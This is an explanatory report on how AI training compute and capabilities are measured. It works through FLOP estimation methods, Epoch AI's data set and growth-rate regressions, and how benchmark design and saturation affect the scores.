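# Tracking AI progress: how training compute and AI capabilities are measured, and how benchmark design shapes the result

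## What is tracked: compute, training runs and test scores

Tracking AI progress means recording, over years, what goes into AI models and how well they perform. The main input recorded is computation, measured as the number of arithmetic steps used to train a model. Performance is recorded as test scores. Researchers use both records to describe how fast the field is moving and to guess where it will be in a few years, and some governments use them to decide which models need extra rules.

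### Models, training and inference

In this report, an AI model is a neural network, which turns an input into an output through a long chain of multiplications and additions. The model's parameters are the adjustable numbers in that chain, and a large model can have more than a trillion of them. Language models handle text as tokens, which are often short words or pieces of longer ones. Given a string of tokens, the network computes a probability for each possible next token. A program picks one, adds it to the string and runs the network again.

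The parameters start out as random numbers, and a training run turns them into useful ones. In the first stage, called pre-training, the developer feeds the network an enormous body of text. An algorithm compares the network's prediction of each next token with the actual one, then adjusts the parameters slightly to improve that prediction. The resulting network can continue a text but is still poor at following instructions.

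Post-training is the training a developer does after pre-training. Developers train the model further on examples of good answers. They also use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and an algorithm adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring attempts more likely. According to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, a news summary of that year's International AI Safety Report, capability improvements increasingly come from post-training.

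Inference is the use of the finished model, with its parameters fixed. It also uses computation, sometimes a lot, because a "reasoning model" writes out long working before it answers. Training compute excludes this computation, but it includes running the model during reinforcement learning, which can be most of the total. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute, notes that AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing system from 2017, used most of its training compute to generate its own training data through simulated games.

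### A quantity and a speed

One FLOP is one floating-point operation, an arithmetic step such as an addition or a multiplication. A model's training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train it, while a chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second. Writers often confuse the two, partly because "FLOPS" can stand for either.

AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition network that set off the deep learning boom, shows how training compute can be estimated from chip speed and training time. Its makers trained it for five to six days on two graphics chips, each with a top speed of 1.58 × 10¹² FLOP per second. Chips rarely run at top speed, so OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018), the analysis that began the regular tracking of compute, assumed they ran at a third of it. Two chips × 1.58 × 10¹² × 0.33 × 475,200 seconds (five and a half days) comes to about 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP.

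OpenAI reported its figures in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is 10¹⁵ operations per second for a day, or about 10²⁰ operations. Like the kilowatt-hour, the unit multiplies a rate by a time, so it measures total computation rather than speed. Most later work gives the total number of operations directly, in FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that training took 3 × 10²³ FLOP for GPT-3 (2020) and 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-4 (2023), which is 40 million times the training compute of AlexNet.

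### Benchmarks and scores

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, called items, with a scoring rule. For example, a benchmark might have 100 word problems, one of which is "A train leaves at 9:40 and arrives at 11:05. How many minutes does the journey take?" The model gets a point for each item if its final number matches the answer key (85 here), and its score is the percentage of items it gets right.

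Now suppose the best model scores 20% in the first year, 55% in the second, 96% in the third and 98% in the fourth. The second-year model is plainly better than the first, but the difference between the last two could be luck. On 100 items, a model that gets 97% of such problems right in the long run will typically score a point or two above or below that by chance. The fourth-year model might be vastly better at mathematics than the third-year model, but the benchmark has saturated, meaning that scores are now too close to 100% to show such a difference.

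AI models often become too capable for existing tests to measure. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do on a computer, released a larger set of tasks in January 2026, and its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described the set as "now nearly saturated". METR uses these tasks to estimate a model's time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that the model is expected to complete half the time. Since May 2026, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* has warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks.

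Real benchmarks vary much more than the word problems. The company Artificial Analysis runs nine of them and averages the results into its Intelligence Index. *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, published by the company, says that HLE-Diamond has 1,000 open-answer questions and that a second language model checks each answer against the key. Terminal-Bench 4.0 has only 66 tasks, each done at a computer's command line and graded pass or fail by an automatic test. The tests in the index change as models reach near-top scores on the old ones. An earlier revision replaced saturated knowledge tests with harder business tasks, according to *Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index*.

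### Growth rates, doubling times and logarithmic axes

If training compute were plotted on a linear scale in a chart 20 centimetres tall, with GPT-4 at the top, GPT-3 would be 3 millimetres above the baseline. AlexNet would be 5 nanometres above it, a distance too small to print.

On a logarithmic axis, each equal step upward multiplies the quantity by the same factor, usually ten. A factor of ten is called an order of magnitude, or OOM. The three models then sit at 17.7, 23.5 and 25.3 steps, so all of them are visible. More importantly, growth by a constant factor each year becomes a straight line. The slope of the line is the growth rate, and a bend means that the growth rate has changed. Errors are harder to see, though, because an estimate that is wrong by a factor of three is off by only half a step. Percentage scores cannot keep multiplying past 100, so charts of them normally use an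 ordinary axis.

Some sources state growth as a yearly factor and others as a doubling time, and the conversion is short. If a quantity grows by a factor g each year, then after t years it has grown by gᵗ. Setting gᵗ = 2 and solving gives t = ln 2 / ln g, in years, so

months to double = 12 × ln 2 / ln g

Epoch AI puts growth in the training compute of notable models since 2010 at 4.4 times a year. The doubling time is 12 × ln 2 / ln 4.4 = 12 × 0.693 / 1.482, or about 5.6 months. Conversely, the annual growth factor is 2 to the power of 12 divided by the doubling time in months. A doubling every 7 months is 2^1.71, or about 3.3 times a year. A doubling every 3.6 months is 2^3.33, or about 10 times a year, which is one order of magnitude (OOM).

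Readers can check conversions against Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard of current growth rates that lists each trend in all three forms. For example, it gives growth of 5 times a year as a doubling time of 5.2 months and as 0.7 orders of magnitude (OOM) a year.

Small differences in doubling time lead to large differences in growth. Over five years, a quantity that doubles every 5.7 months grows about 1,500-fold, while one that doubles every 3.4 months grows about 205,000-fold.

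### Why both records are needed

Training compute can be measured in the same unit, floating-point operations (FLOP), for a network from 1959 and a language model from this year. No test has stayed in use for nearly that long. OpenAI wrote in 2018 that better algorithms and data also drive progress but are hard to track, while compute is "unusually quantifiable". Compute also correlates fairly closely with capability, and Epoch AI called it "the best predictor of broad AI capabilities we have". Regulators can apply a compute threshold without running any tests. The EU's AI Act places additional requirements on models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Over 30 models had crossed that threshold by June 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*.

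A compute figure doesn't show how well the developer used the compute. OpenAI's *AI and efficiency* reports that in machine translation, a new network design called the Transformer surpassed an older one three years later with 61 times less training compute. By the formula above, the compute needed halved about every six months. Nearly all of today's language models descend from the original Transformer, but a ranking of 2017 systems by training compute would have placed it far below AlphaGo Zero. It took 0.089 petaflop/s-days to train, about 15 times as much as AlexNet but a tiny fraction of what AlphaGo Zero used that year.

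Size misleads in a similar way. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about new models, pointed out in August 2026 that Qwen 3.8 27B, with 27 billion parameters, scored 52 on the Artificial Analysis index. That was one point behind two models with 753 billion and 1.7 trillion. (Parameter count is not the same as training compute, but each token usually costs more FLOP in a bigger network.)

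Scores are closer to what people want to know, but they cover only the items on the test and don't show why a model improved. A ten-point gain may come from a larger training run, a better method, more tokens allowed at test time, or test questions that leaked into the training data. High scores also don't guarantee useful work. In November 2026, Epoch AI gave six models real tasks from its own office, and none met the standard it sets for employees. The six included the top two models on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, according to Epoch AI's *Publications* page.

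Researchers need records of both training compute and test scores to estimate how much compute a given score takes and how quickly that amount is falling.

### How compute tracking began

OpenAI published its analysis on 16 May 2018. It covered well-known results that used a lot of compute for their time and came with enough detail for an estimate, aiming to estimate each within a factor of two or three. From AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero, the compute used in the largest training runs grew 300,000-fold, doubling every 3.4 months. That is about 18 doublings in a little over five years. OpenAI estimated that growth would have been only sevenfold under Moore's law, the rule of thumb that computing performance doubles about every two years. Faster chips explained part of the difference, but OpenAI attributed most of it to researchers continually finding ways to use more chips at once and being willing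 to pay for them. An addendum extended the record back to the perceptron, an early neural network of 1959, and found a doubling time of about two years up to 2012.

The trend then seemed to stall. In 2021 the researcher Alex Lyzhov calculated that GPT-3, the most compute-intensive model of 2020, had used only 1.5 times as much compute as the most compute-intensive model of 2017, which meant that the doubling time after 2018 was longer than two years.

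*Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) offered a way to reconcile the two findings. It covered 123 systems, compared with OpenAI's 15. Training compute in this larger dataset doubled roughly every 20 months before 2010, close to Moore's law, and roughly every six months afterwards. The paper separated out a small group of very large systems, starting with AlphaGo in late 2015, which used about a hundred times as much compute as the rest and doubled about every ten months. On this reading, the earlier analyses had each fitted a single trend to two groups. OpenAI's period ended with the first very large systems, which made its trend steep, while Lyzhov's began just after them, which made that trend nearly flat.

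I find no firm test of that split in the paper, and its basis is thin.

Sevilla and colleagues chose the large systems by intuition, justified the choice afterwards with a statistical threshold, and wrote that they were not confident in the distinction. The large-scale trend is based on 16 systems.

Their tables list the pre-2010 slope as 0.2 OOM a year and the fitted doubling time as 21.3 months. A slope of 0.2 OOM a year converts to a doubling every 18 months, and the two doubling times differ because the slope is rounded to one decimal place.

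### Who keeps the records

Epoch AI grew out of that paper. It began in 2021 as a group of volunteers collecting data on machine learning models and, according to Epoch AI's *Making sense of AI*, was founded as an organisation after the paper's success. The paper's data set became Epoch AI's public database, which by November 2026 covered over 3,700 models from 1950 onwards, according to its *AI scaling*. Epoch AI also runs benchmarks, including the mathematics test FrontierMath, and keeps data on chips and data centres.

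METR focuses on AI agents, which are models that software equips with tools and lets work through a task step by step. Its funding comes from donations and a small contract with the European AI Office. It accepts no funding from AI companies, but it uses significant amounts of free model access from them and has worked with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon on pilot risk assessments. Artificial Analysis, the company that produces the Intelligence Index, tests a wide range of commercial and open models under standard settings.

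Governments also test AI models. Britain set up what is now the UK AI Security Institute in 2023. It had studied more than 30 frontier systems by the time of its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025. Much of its work concerns security, such as whether a model can find software flaws or help with laboratory procedures, and it withholds details of its riskiest tests. The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST. NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI* describes it as industry's main point of contact in the US government for testing frontier AI; recent NIST notices use the name CAISSI. Both belong to an international network of government bodies that CAISI founded in November 2024. The network has since published a list of agreed practices and open questions for automated AI evaluations,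 according to NIST's *International Consensus and Open Questions on Best Practices for Automated AI Evaluations*.

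## Estimating the compute used in one training run

Few developers of leading models publish how much compute they used, so most published figures are estimates. Epoch AI prefers to calculate the number of operations from the model's size and the amount of training data, according to *Estimation*, part of its database documentation. If those are unknown, it works from the number of chips and how long they ran. For the most secretive developers, it relies on clues such as spending and benchmark scores.

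### Counting the operations

A network layer with three inputs and two outputs has six parameters, one for each connection. Each output is a weighted sum of the three inputs, so each parameter requires about one multiplication and one addition. A network with N parameters therefore needs about 2N FLOP to process a token, a step known as the forward pass.

Training adds a backward pass, which works out how each parameter affected the error in the prediction. At every layer this takes two calculations, each about as large as the forward one. One finds the effect of the layer's parameters. The other finds the effect of its inputs, which the layer before needs for its own calculation. The backward pass thus costs about 4N FLOP, which brings the total to 6N per token. For D tokens of training data, the training compute C is

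C ≈ 6ND

If the developer goes through the same data twice, D counts every token twice.

Mixture-of-experts models contain many sub-networks, called experts, and send each token through only a few of them. For these models, N should be the number of active parameters, those used to process a given token. DeepSeek-V2, a Chinese model from 2024, has 236 billion parameters but uses only 21 billion per token, and it was trained on 8.1 trillion tokens. The active parameters give 6 × 2.1 × 10¹⁰ × 8.1 × 10¹² ≈ 1.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which matches the figure Epoch AI uses. Using all 236 billion parameters would give 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about eleven times as much and enough to put the model over the EU's legal threshold.

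6ND also leaves out part of the computation for attention, the step in which the network compares each token with earlier ones. That computation grows with the length of the text, so the formula is least accurate for models trained on very long documents.

Reinforcement learning is a bigger problem, because the model has to generate attempts before it can be trained on them. Generating them requires only forward passes, which take 2N FLOP per token, while training takes the usual 6N. Suppose a model with 100 billion active parameters generates 10 trillion tokens of attempts, and the developer trains it on half of them. Generation takes 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP and training takes 3 × 10²⁴, so applying 6ND to only the tokens used for training would miss two-fifths of the total. Developers rarely disclose how many tokens their models generated during training, so outsiders usually can't make this correction.

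### Chips and running time

The second method, which OpenAI used for AlexNet, starts from the hardware:

C = number of chips × peak FLOP per second per chip × utilisation × seconds

Utilisation is the share of peak speed that the chips reach. They spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or from each other. Epoch AI puts typical utilisation in large training runs at 30–50%.

OpenAI wrote that training iGPT-L, one version of its 2020 image-generating model ImageGPT, took the equivalent of one Nvidia V100 chip running for roughly 2,500 days. A V100 can do 1.25 × 10¹⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP) per second on 16-bit numbers. Epoch AI assumed 30% utilisation, meaning the chip averaged 30% of that speed, so its estimate is 2,500 days × 86,400 seconds per day × 1.25 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second × 0.3 ≈ 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP.

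OpenAI hadn't said that it used 16-bit numbers, so Epoch AI inferred this from the year and the size of the company. The number format matters because a chip's peak speed is higher for shorter numbers. MedBERT, a medical language model, trained on a single V100 for a week, but its developers didn't report the number format or whether they used the chip's specialised matrix circuits. Those omissions alone leave a fourfold uncertainty in the compute estimate.

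Utilisation is usually a guess too. When Epoch AI broke down the growth of training compute into its causes, it had utilisation figures for only 22 models. This guesswork is the main reason to count operations where possible. But the hardware method can be used without knowing anything about the model itself, which helps because reporters often learn the size of a cluster long before anyone learns a parameter count.

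### Llama 3.1 405B, both ways

Meta published enough about Llama 3.1 405B, a language model it released in 2024, to try both methods. The model has 405 billion parameters, all of them active, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens. Counting operations gives

6 × 4.05 × 10¹¹ × 1.56 × 10¹³ ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP

For the hardware estimate, Meta's model card lists 30.84 million GPU-hours on Nvidia H100 chips, and its technical report gives a utilisation of 38–43%, depending on the setup. An H100's peak speed on 16-bit numbers is 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second. At full speed, the chips would have done 30.84 million × 3,600 × 9.89 × 10¹⁴ ≈ 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Multiplying by the utilisation gives 4.2–4.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is 10–25% more than the operation count.

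Lost time explains part of the gap, because Meta measured utilisation while training was running normally, but GPU-hours also include time when the chips do no useful work. Meta reported 466 interruptions in one 54-day stretch, with the chips doing effective training work a little over 90% of the time. Attention explains some of the rest, adding about 4% to the operation count at the 8,192-token text length Meta used for much of pre-training. Together these corrections can explain most of the difference, and a 25% error is small for this field.

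### When the developer discloses little

Chip-hours can be estimated from spending. Comments from Anthropic suggested that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in 2025, cost "a few tens of millions of dollars" to train. If that means $30 million, and an H100 costs $2 an hour, the run used 15 million chip-hours, or about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP at 40% utilisation. Epoch AI recorded 3.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, with a range from 1.1 × 10²⁵ to 1.0 × 10²⁶.

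Training compute can also be estimated from a site's power capacity. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, but servers, networking and cooling add to that, and the average draw is below the maximum. Adjusting for these factors as Epoch AI does gives about 1.3 kilowatts per chip. A 100-megawatt site could run about 78,000 H100s, and at 40% utilisation they would do roughly 2.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days. This estimate assumes the whole site worked on one model, which an outsider usually can't check.

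Researchers can estimate a model's training compute from its benchmark scores even when the hardware is unknown. For each benchmark, Epoch AI fits an S-shaped curve of score against training compute to models with known compute. It then uses the curve to estimate how much compute a typical model would have needed to reach the model's score. The final estimate is the median across benchmarks.

Epoch AI tested the method by hiding the known training compute of some models and estimating it. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% interval from 1.1 to 5. The estimate for Llama 3.1 405B was 2.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about a third too low, and the estimate for DeepSeek-V2 was 4.6 times the true figure.

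DeepSeek-V2's error shows the main weakness. A developer with better methods gets higher scores from the same compute, so the curve overestimates the compute used. Methods also improve over time, and Epoch AI declined to estimate Gemini 2.0 Pro this way because the result would probably have been too high. It also excludes reasoning models, which owe part of their scores to the compute they use while answering. These two exclusions rule out most of today's leading models. The overestimates may be large. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer said that most Claude models released in 2026 used less than 10²⁶ FLOP. Grok 3, a much weaker model from early 2025, used 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP by Epoch AI's estimate.

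Studying how benchmark scores depend on compute is circular if the compute figures were themselves estimated from scores. Epoch AI's database labels such figures so that researchers can exclude them.

Some estimates require judgement. Inflection AI said that its model Inflection-2.5 used 40% of the compute of GPT-4. Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4 is 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which would put Inflection-2.5 at 8.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. But Inflection AI had reported 1.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP for its previous model, which did worse on a range of benchmarks. Epoch AI assumed that the newer model had used at least as much compute and recorded 1.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

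### Grok 4 and GPT-6 Astra

Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, for some time had the highest public estimate of training compute, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Epoch AI started from what it knew about Grok 3's training and made assumptions about how far xAI had scaled it up, based largely on public statements that Epoch calls "often vague". It estimated that the run took 246 million H100-hours, which would have cost $490 million at about $2 per H100-hour and used 310 gigawatt-hours of electricity.

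The chip-hours and the FLOP figure are hard to reconcile. At an H100's 16-bit peak, 246 million hours would give 8.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP, so a total of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP implies 57% utilisation, which is above the typical range. Reinforcement learning tends to lower utilisation, because generating text token by token leaves much of a chip's arithmetic capacity idle. At 40% utilisation, the total would be 3.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. One possible explanation is that xAI did some of the training with 8-bit numbers, for which an H100's peak speed is twice as high. Either way, the discrepancy is less than a factor of two.

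The highest estimate of training compute is now about 9.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. Our World in Data, which republishes Epoch AI's figures, gave this estimate in December.

That figure is plausible given what OpenAI and Nvidia have said about the hardware. According to PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest*, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman described the training run as the company's first on more than 100,000 GPUs. Each of Nvidia's Blackwell chips can do about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second on 16-bit numbers. At 40% utilisation, 100,000 of them would do 10²⁰ FLOP per second and take about 109 days to complete the run.

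The same article misreads a post by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, as referring to more than 100,000 server racks rather than GPUs. Each rack of that type holds 72 GPUs, so anyone who relied on the article's figure would overestimate the compute 72-fold.

### How far off an estimate may be

Epoch AI gives each record in its database one of three confidence grades. Each grade corresponds to a 90% interval, so about one true value in ten should fall outside its interval.

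| Grade | True value is probably within | Typical basis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Confident | a factor of 3 | The developer reported the figure, or only utilisation is missing |
| Likely | a factor of 10 | Some important details are ambiguous, as with MedBERT |
| Speculative | a factor of 31 | Training time and hardware are themselves mostly guesses |

Epoch AI gives GPT-4 as an example of a Speculative record, because the estimate relies on second-hand reports about its hardware and training time. The factors apply in both directions, so the grade, taken literally, puts GPT-4's training compute anywhere from 7 × 10²³ to 6.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The lower end is about twice the compute of GPT-3, and the upper end is more than Grok 4's. Few people who follow the field would consider either likely. The grades are broad, and each record gets only one, set by the most uncertain of its compute, parameter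 count and data size. A compute estimate can therefore be more certain than its grade suggests.

Still, a small difference between two estimates doesn't reliably show which model used more compute. The estimate for GPT-6 Astra is 1.9 times the one for Grok 4, and even two Confident records that close together could be in the wrong order. A Speculative estimate of 10²⁶ FLOP is too uncertain to show whether a model passed a legal threshold of 10²⁵.

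About half of the 1,102 notable models in Epoch AI's database, including many of the newest leading ones, have no compute figure, according to Our World in Data. The companies that built these models could fill the gaps quickly because, as Ritchie (2026) points out in *AI leaders say they want to be transparent*, they already have to know the numbers for regulatory reporting.

### What a single figure leaves out

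Epoch AI uses "training compute" to mean the compute for a model's final training run. The figure excludes the many smaller models that a developer trains beforehand to find out which methods work, and any large run that the developer abandons because it goes badly. Estimates based on GPU-hours include work that the developer had to repeat after a crash during the final run, but 6ND estimates do not.

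Epoch AI concluded that GPT-5's final training run used less compute than GPT-4.5's, but that developing GPT-5 probably took more compute in total once experiments are included. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024 and was projected to spend $9 billion in 2025. Epoch AI estimates that the training run for Grok 4, one of the most expensive of its time, cost $490 million, which would have been about 5% of OpenAI's projected 2025 spending on that compute.

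Epoch AI has estimated that OpenAI used only a minority of its 2024 research and development compute for the final training runs of released models. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Josh You of Epoch AI says the big companies use a lot of compute for experiments to find the best training recipes. So a company can make rapid progress for a year or more while its largest training run stays the same size.

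The figure can also leave out post-training. Epoch AI records fine-tuning (further training of an already trained model) in a separate column, and decides what belongs there partly by how developers describe their work. Two developers who do the same training but describe it differently may therefore have different totals.

Estimates usually also leave out the compute used to generate synthetic data, which is training text written by another model. Generating a trillion tokens with a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B takes 2 × 4.05 × 10¹¹ × 10¹² ≈ 8 × 10²³ FLOP, about 2% of the compute used to train that model. The share is higher if the developer selects the best trillion tokens from a much larger output.

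Serving users also takes compute. Inference uses about 2N FLOP per token and training uses 6N, so a model's inference compute overtakes its training compute once it has processed three times as many tokens as it was trained on. For Llama 3.1 405B, that is 47 trillion tokens. A popular model can reach that total quickly, especially if it writes out long reasoning before each answer.

Outsiders are starting to get some information about these other uses. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five leading developers have for research, training and inference. Anthropic has published a snapshot of its own compute allocation in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*.

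## Building the data set and fitting the compute trend

The estimated growth rate of training compute depends on which models are in the sample. Epoch AI's database includes many small research systems alongside the leading ones, and a single trend line fitted to all of them would describe neither group well. Epoch AI therefore fits its published trends to selected groups of models.

### Which models count

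Epoch AI finds models through literature reviews, conference proceedings and outside suggestions, and runs an automated web search for new releases every week. It aims to add major models within two weeks. It calls a model notable if the model meets any one of five criteria:

- it improved on the best result on a recognised benchmark
- its paper has over 1,000 citations
- it has over a million monthly users
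- it has great historical significance
- it cost over $1 million to develop

The cost criterion isn't in the list Epoch AI gave with its main trend analysis in 2024. It could steepen the trend, because it includes expensive recent models regardless of what they achieved, while few models from 2012 cost that much. The citation criterion may also steepen the trend, because a new paper needs time to collect 1,000 citations. A small academic model from last year is therefore less likely to qualify than an equally good one from 2015.

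Even so, training compute varies widely among notable models from the same year. Epoch AI lists PeptideBERT, a biology model from August 2023, at 4.9 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. GPT-4, released in March 2023, used about 430 million times as much.

Epoch AI defines a frontier model as one that was among the top 10 by training compute when it was released. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese language model released in December 2024, used 3.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The tenth-ranked model on Epoch AI's list at the time had used 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about six times as much, so DeepSeek-V3 counts as notable but not as a frontier model, regardless of how well it did on tests.

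The choice of 10 is arbitrary, but Epoch AI tried every number from 1 to 20 and found that the growth rate changed little. Selecting models by a fixed compute threshold would affect the growth rate more. Epoch AI also keeps a list of "large-scale" models, those above 10²³ FLOP. The earliest notable model on it is AlphaStar, a game-playing system from October 2019. A trend fitted to this list would be too flat, because the threshold excludes the smaller models from the early years but keeps most of the later models.

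### Fitting the line

The regression is a straight line through the logarithm of compute:

log₁₀ C = a + b × year

Here C is a model's training compute, and b is the slope of the line, in orders of magnitude per year. Compute grows by a factor of 10ᵇ each year, so a slope of 0.64 means it multiplies by about 4.4 annually. Least squares finds the a and b that minimize the sum of the squared vertical distances between the points and the line.

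Five OpenAI models from Epoch AI's list are enough to try it.

| Model | Release | Training compute (FLOP) | log₁₀ C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-1 | June 2018 | 1.8 × 10¹⁹ | 19.3 |
| GPT-2 | February 2019 | 1.9 × 10²¹ | 21.3 |
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 3.1 × 10²³ | 23.5 |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 25.3 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 2.1 × 10²⁶ | 26.3 |

The slope through all five is 0.97, or growth of 9.3 times a year. Without GPT-1 it falls to 0.79, or 6.2 times a year. Starting at GPT-3 gives 0.60, or 4.0 times a year. All three lines use the same company's models, and changing the start date alone more than halves the estimated growth rate.

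Epoch AI gets its intervals mainly by bootstrapping. A program draws a random sample of the same size from the original models, putting each one back after drawing it, so some models appear twice and others not at all. It then refits the line and repeats the procedure, 1,000 times in the 2024 analysis. The middle 90% of the growth rates form the 90% interval. With the five models above, a sample that includes GPT-3 twice and misses GPT-1 gives growth of 5.7 times a year, while one that includes GPT-1 twice and misses GPT-3 gives 11.3. With hundreds of models, the growth rate varies much less between samples.

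Bootstrapping can't reveal an error that affects every draw. Suppose Epoch AI's compute estimates drifted upward, from correct at the start of the period to double the true values at the end. Over 15 years, that would make true growth of 4.4 times a year look like 4.6. Over three years, it would make 4 times a year look like 5. Estimates of a recent change in pace are therefore much more sensitive to this kind of error than estimates of the long-run rate.

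### The main estimates

Most of these figures come from the 2024 analysis. The "top 10" rows use the running top 10 described above, either for all AI models or for language models only.

| Models | Period | Growth per year | 90% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Notable | 2010 to May 2024 | 4.1× | 3.7–4.6 |
| Notable, later data | 2010 to September 2025 | 4.7× | 4.3–5.2 |
| Top 10 | 2010 to May 2024 | 5.3× | 4.9–5.7 |
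| Notable language models | June 2017 to May 2024 | 9.5× | 7.4–12.2 |
| Top 10 language models | mid-2020 to May 2024 | 5.0× | 3.1–7.3 |
| OpenAI's largest | August 2017 to May 2024 | 5× | 3–10 |
| Google DeepMind's largest | July 2012 to May 2024 | 5× | 4–6 |
| Meta AI's largest | July 2015 to May 2024 | 7× | 5–10 |

Epoch AI recommended summarising these estimates as growth of 4–5 times a year. Its best-known figure is 4.4 times a year for notable models since 2010, but the results table under that headline gives 4.7, based on 428 models. The difference is small, with doubling times of 5.6 and 5.4 months, and 4.4 lies inside the interval around 4.7. The fitted line accounts for only 60% of the variation in log compute.

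Language models are the outlier in the table, for the same reason as the five OpenAI models. They started small in 2017 and grew quickly until around the release of GPT-3, when the largest of them matched the largest other AI models. After that, they grew at about the same pace as the rest of the frontier.

Growth in training compute across the frontier as a whole also slowed around 2018. One explanation Epoch AI offers, without much confidence, is that early developers could increase compute quickly by using existing hardware, while runs beyond about 10²² FLOP needed large dedicated clusters. The size of the slowdown depends on whether the data include AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, the Go-playing systems of 2017 whose estimated compute was far above the trend, and on whether the fitted line may jump at the break or only bend. The table gives growth after the break, with 90% intervals.

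| | Line may only bend | Line may also jump |
| --- | --- | --- |
| With the two AlphaGo systems | 3.3× (2.8–4.1) | 4.4× (3.7–5.3) |
| Without them | 4.2× (3.6–4.9) | 4.8× (3.8–6.0) |

Over three years, the lowest of these rates multiplies compute by 37 and the highest by 112. Epoch AI preferred 4.2 because it considered the AlphaGo systems, which used most of their compute to simulate games, atypical of modern AI. The choice may no longer matter, because Epoch AI's September 2025 list puts AlphaGo Zero at 6.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP. That is about a two-hundredth of the figure implied by OpenAI's 2018 analysis and a tenth of what a Google translation system had used the year before AlphaGo Zero.

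As of September 2026, Epoch AI still estimated that training compute for frontier language models had grown about 5× a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of 4× to 6×. The largest known runs are now below this trend. In 2024, Epoch AI checked a range of 4× to 5× a year by projecting forward from GPT-3. The projection for the largest model in March 2023 was 1 × 10²⁵ FLOP at the lower rate and 3 × 10²⁵ at the higher one. GPT-4, released that month, used about 2 × 10²⁵. The same projection for September 2026 gives 1.9 × 10²⁷ FLOP at the lower rate and 7.8 × 10²⁷ at the higher one, while the highest public estimate for any model is 9.4 × 10²⁶, for GPT-6 Astra.

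From GPT-3 to GPT-6 Astra, the compute used in the largest known training run grew by a factor of about 3.6 a year. If the Astra estimate is off by up to a factor of three, the rate could be anywhere from 3.0 to about 4.2, still well below 5. Either the largest runs have grown more slowly than that, or some larger runs are missing from the data set.

### More chips, longer runs, faster chips

Training compute is the number of chips times the speed of each chip times the length of the run, so Epoch AI fitted a separate trend to each of the three, using frontier models since 2018. Their growth factors multiply, so the logarithms add, and each one's share of the growth is its logarithm divided by the sum of all three. The number of chips accounts for ln 1.69 / (ln 1.69 + ln 1.53 + ln 1.41) = 0.525 / 1.294, or 41% of the growth.

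| Factor | Growth per year (10th–90th percentile) | Share of growth | Share if only this factor varies over its range |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Number of chips | 1.69× (1.50–1.91) | 41% | 35–46% |
| Length of run | 1.53× (1.37–1.71) | 33% | 27–38% |
| Speed of each chip | 1.41× (1.36–1.48) | 27% | 24–29% |

The shares in the table are calculated from Epoch AI's growth rates. The last column is only a rough guide to the uncertainty, because all three factors are uncertain at once.

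The three growth rates multiply to 3.6, while training compute grew by a factor of 4.2 a year in the same data. The figures differ because some developers disclose how many chips they used but not for how long, or the reverse, so each trend is based on a somewhat different set of models. When Epoch AI used only models with values for all three quantities, the product grew by a factor of 4.3 a year.

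The ranking of the factors is fairly robust. Epoch AI repeated the analysis with the top 5 and top 15 models and found no statistically significant differences, although the number of chips accounted for 48% of growth in the top 5, compared with 40% in the top 10. Starting in 2017 instead of 2018 raised the estimated growth in chip speed from 1.4 to 1.6 times a year. Epoch AI left out utilisation, which seemed to improve by about 1.1 times a year, because few developers report it.

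More chips and longer runs together increase the number of chip-hours by a factor of about 2.6 each year (1.69 × 1.53). Epoch AI's separate estimate of growth in the cost of training the largest models is close to this, at 2.4 times a year, which supports the view that most of the growth in compute has come from spending more money.

### The missing models

The regression can use only models with a compute figure. Epoch AI's September 2025 list omits GPT-5, Claude 4 and every version of Gemini 2, and its only Google entry for 2025 is an earth-science model. Most of the other 2025 entries are Chinese or open-weight models.

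A larger sample of the same kind wouldn't fix these gaps, because they aren't random. Developers that compete at the frontier have the most reason to withhold details, and when their models drop out of a top 10, smaller or older models replace them. The training compute of the tenth-ranked model rose from 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP in December 2024 to only 3.0 × 10²⁵ in September 2025, whereas growth of 5 times a year would have tripled it. Half of the September top 10 dated from 2023 or 2024.

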